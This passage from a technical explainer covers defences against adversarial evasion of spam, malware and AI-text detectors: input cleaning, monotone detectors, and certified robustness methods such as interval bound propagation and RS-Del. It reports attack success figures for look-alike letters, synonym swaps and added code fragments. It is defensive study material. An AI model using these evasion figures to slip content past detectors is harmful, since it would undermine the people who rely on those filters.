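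Mady and colleagues report in their abstract that detection rose from 11.05% to 96.98% for look-alike letters, but the first figure is for a model trained on cleaned texts and the second is for one trained on uncleaned texts. For the model trained on uncleaned texts, cleaning the input texts when the model was used raised detection from 85.78% to 96.98% for look-alikes and from 73.80% to 96.98% for invisible characters. Cleaning made almost no difference on collections without altered characters.

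### Correcting spelling

A spelling corrector replaces words missing from its dictionary with similar words that are in it. This removes most random typos, but it also rewrites names, slang and new product names. "Herat", the misspelling of "heart" from an earlier example, is also a city in Afghanistan and is as close to "heat" as to "heart", so a corrector may leave it unchanged or choose the wrong word. Correction does little against attacks that replace whole words, as Dyrmishi and colleagues found with a spelling and grammar checker.

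Correcting text can also remove signs of spam, such as the spelling "fr3e", which few legitimate senders use. To keep those signs, the classifier can receive both the corrected text and a record of what changed. Shill and Nandi describe a 2025 detector that does this with character normalisation. The record needs testing on legitimate messages too, because people paste invisible characters into their texts by accident.

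No clean-up step can reverse a synonym swap, because the new word is as valid as the old one. In Shill and Nandi's test, replacing about a fifth of the words cut the share of AI texts that one detector caught from 74% to 30%, and clean-up could not restore the original words.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

Adding features to an input never lowers a monotone detector's score, so an attacker cannot get a malicious input past it by adding harmless-looking features. This holds even for features that nobody thought of during training.

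Setting the negative weights to zero makes the earlier five-feature linear detector (weights +2, +1, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, malware at a score of 0 or more) monotone:

| App | Features | Original score | Monotone score, bias −0.5 | Monotone score, bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware A | 1, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Malware A with additions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Malware B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
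| Harmless app | 2, 3, 4 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The additions no longer help malware A. But the monotone detector either flags the harmless app or misses malware B, depending on the bias. No choice of weights avoids this, because the harmless app has every feature that malware B has, so any monotone detector must score the app at least as high.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured the cost on Android apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 new labels, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. A white-box attacker could add up to 100 code fragments to each app. The attack succeeded on at least 96% of detected malware against every ordinary detector in the table, and never against a monotone one:

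| Type of detector | F1 score, ordinary | F1 score, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Network that reads every feature string (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

If both versions in the last row caught half of the malware, their F1 scores would imply about 116 and 221 false alarms for every 100 correct alarms.

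MalSets, the monotone detector in the last row, turns each feature's name into an embedding and then into 200 numbers. It keeps only the largest value at each position across the app's features, then computes the score as a weighted sum with no negative weights, so adding a feature can't lower the score. For example, with two positions, features giving (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) combine to (0.9, 0.4), and adding a feature with (0.5, 0.8) changes this to (0.9, 0.8). An ordinary network adds the values up, which lets a harmless feature cancel a malicious one. Making only the last layer of DeepDrebin monotone left it open to attack every time.

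Monotonicity harms detection less when the detector reads every string. Herzog and colleagues report that some harmless app could match all the evidence visible to the detector for 32% of the malware when detectors read a fixed list of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when they read every string. Reading every string also helps with drift, because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year.

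Whether the guarantee justifies a lower F1 score when there is no attack depends on how many attackers use additions. In another test, the attacker altered all new malware and the detectors learned from the altered apps each month. The F1 score of the ordinary network that uses every string fell from 48.1 to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker also pushed apps far enough past the threshold to avoid human review. MalSets stayed at 38.4.

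The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, because Herzog and colleagues leave such attackers out of their threat model. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) had already objected that deletions are often easy for an attacker. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) recommends choosing features that the attacker can only increase. It also proves that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one. The difficulty is therefore finding features that attackers can't remove. For example, a monotone spam filter would stop Lowd and Meek's good-word attacks, but a spammer could still remove a sign of spam by misspelling "free".

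### Proving that replaced words cannot change the label

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no version in its perturbation set changes the classifier's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof. Accuracy under any attack that stays within the perturbation sets is at least as high as certified accuracy.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word with any of up to eight similar words. A typical film review then has about 10³¹ versions. Their method, interval bound propagation, finds the smallest and largest value that each number in a word's embedding can take across the permitted replacements. It then uses those ranges to compute lower and upper bounds on the output of each layer of the network.

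Suppose a filter adds up two-number word embeddings and computes a score of 2 × (first sum) − (second sum) − 1, with spam above 0. The message is "free prize":

| Word | Permitted versions and embeddings | Range of first number | Range of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | free (1.0, 0.2), complimentary (0.8, 0.1), gratis (0.9, 0.3) | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| prize | prize (0.9, 0.3), award (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

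The first sum is at least 1.5 and the second at most 0.7, so the score is at least 2 × 1.5 − 0.7 − 1 = 1.3. All six versions are therefore above the threshold. The true minimum is 1.5, which is higher than the bound because the bound is calculated from the embedding (0.8, 0.3), which no permitted word has. The gap between the bound and the true minimum grows from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the loss under attack.

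Their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on film reviews, and a genetic attack lowered its accuracy only to 75.0%, so the bound was nearly exact. An ordinary network fell to 7.9% under the same attack. Clean accuracy dropped from 89% to 81%. Treating similar words as identical would not have worked, because chains of similar words would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good" and "terrible", into one group.

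The method suits shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found its bounds too loose to use on BERT, and certified 76.45% on film reviews with a different method.

### Proving robustness to inserted, deleted and replaced bytes

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, classify many copies of a file, each with a random selection of bytes deleted, and let the copies vote. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. If each byte has a probability p of deletion, all r of them disappear from a copy with probability pʳ, which leaves the same bytes as the same deletions would have left of the original. The attack can therefore cost the correct label at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. Huang and colleagues prove the same bound for insertions and deletions. With a majority vote between two labels, the certified radius, or number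 of edits covered, is

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

where μ is the share of votes for the predicted label. With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.95, this gives 119 bytes. After 119 edits, the label still has at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.995¹¹⁹ = 50.07% of the votes, but after 120 it might have only 49.8%. In practice μ is an estimate from about a thousand copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

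On one collection of Windows programs, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered MalConv's clean accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, and certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. Even a unanimous vote would certify only 138 bytes at this deletion rate, so a larger radius requires more deletion. Deleting 99.9% raised the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered clean accuracy to 83.7%. On a second collection, clean accuracy fell to 86.9% and the median radius was 68 bytes.

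Deletion leaves too little of a short input to classify. Deleting 99.5% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads would leave about eight bytes. Deleting 90% of a 160-character text message would leave 16 characters, and the largest possible certified radius would still be only six edits.

### Limiting the change per edit

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much one character edit can change a network's scores. The margin is the predicted label's score minus that of its nearest rival. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives G, the most the margin can change per edit. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down.

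If the limits for a network's embeddings, filter and output layer are 2, 0.8 and 0.5, then G, the most that one edit can reduce the margin, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. A message with a margin of 1.9 has a certified radius of 2 edits, because 1.9 / 0.8 = 2.375, which rounds down to 2. Two edits leave a margin of at least 0.3, but three might change the label. Dividing each layer's output by its limit during training keeps G at 1 or below.

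On news topics, clean accuracy was 74.80%, and certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Accuracy under a strong attack was 62.20% and 46.47% respectively, so the proof fails to cover many texts that are probably safe. For one edit, checking every edited version of a text certified 62.07%, but took 29 seconds instead of about a hundredth of a second. The restriction also lowers clean accuracy. On short film reviews, it fell from 87.2% to 66.6%, where always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. The method covers only convolutional networks, not models such as BERT.

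### Certified radii and real attacks

A guarantee against changes to one or two characters covers few real attacks. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), an attack on a detector of AI-written text evaded it 13% of the time with about 15 look-alike letters per text, and 41% of the time with about 60. Gao and colleagues' typo attack used 30 edits per email. Clean-up is a better defence here because it can reverse 60 look-alikes as easily as one.

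Jia and colleagues' guarantee against word substitutions holds even if an attacker changes every word, but it covers at most eight possible replacements for each one. TextFooler chooses from up to 50. The guarantee also doesn't cover a spammer who rewrites or adds a sentence.

The 13 byte changes that fooled Magika would fall within a certified radius of 137, but that radius comes from a different classifier. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks on their malware detector without limiting the number of edits, and four produced files far outside the certified radius. The detector still had the lowest attack success rate on four of the six attacks, so random deletion can help even outside the radius it certifies.

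The table matches each remaining gap to the response that the evidence favours:

| Remaining gap | Response | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen family: altered characters | Clean every input in use, and keep altered examples in the training data | The look-alike table must contain the attacker's characters, and clean-up can damage other scripts |
| Unseen family: replaced words or added sentences | Add examples of that family to adversarial training; until then, let classifiers that split text differently vote | Voting raises false alarms, and word certificates cover only listed replacements |
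| Larger budget: more added features | Use a monotone detector, which has no limit on additions | MalSets lost a fifth of its F1 score on unaltered apps |
| Larger budget: more changed bytes | Use random deletion for long files, or keyed preprocessing if attackers have only a public copy of the model | Certified radii are small compared with many attacks, and a key can leak |
| New capability: new things to add | Use a monotone detector, or run new rounds of adversarial training with the new modifications | Training helps only after the defender learns of the modifications |
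| New capability: removing or disguising features | Choose features that attackers can't remove, and train on the new modification | Monotonicity gives no protection here |
| Drift | Retrain regularly with new labelled data and new adversarial examples, and read all feature strings instead of a fixed list | Requires continued labelling, and new attacks at every update |
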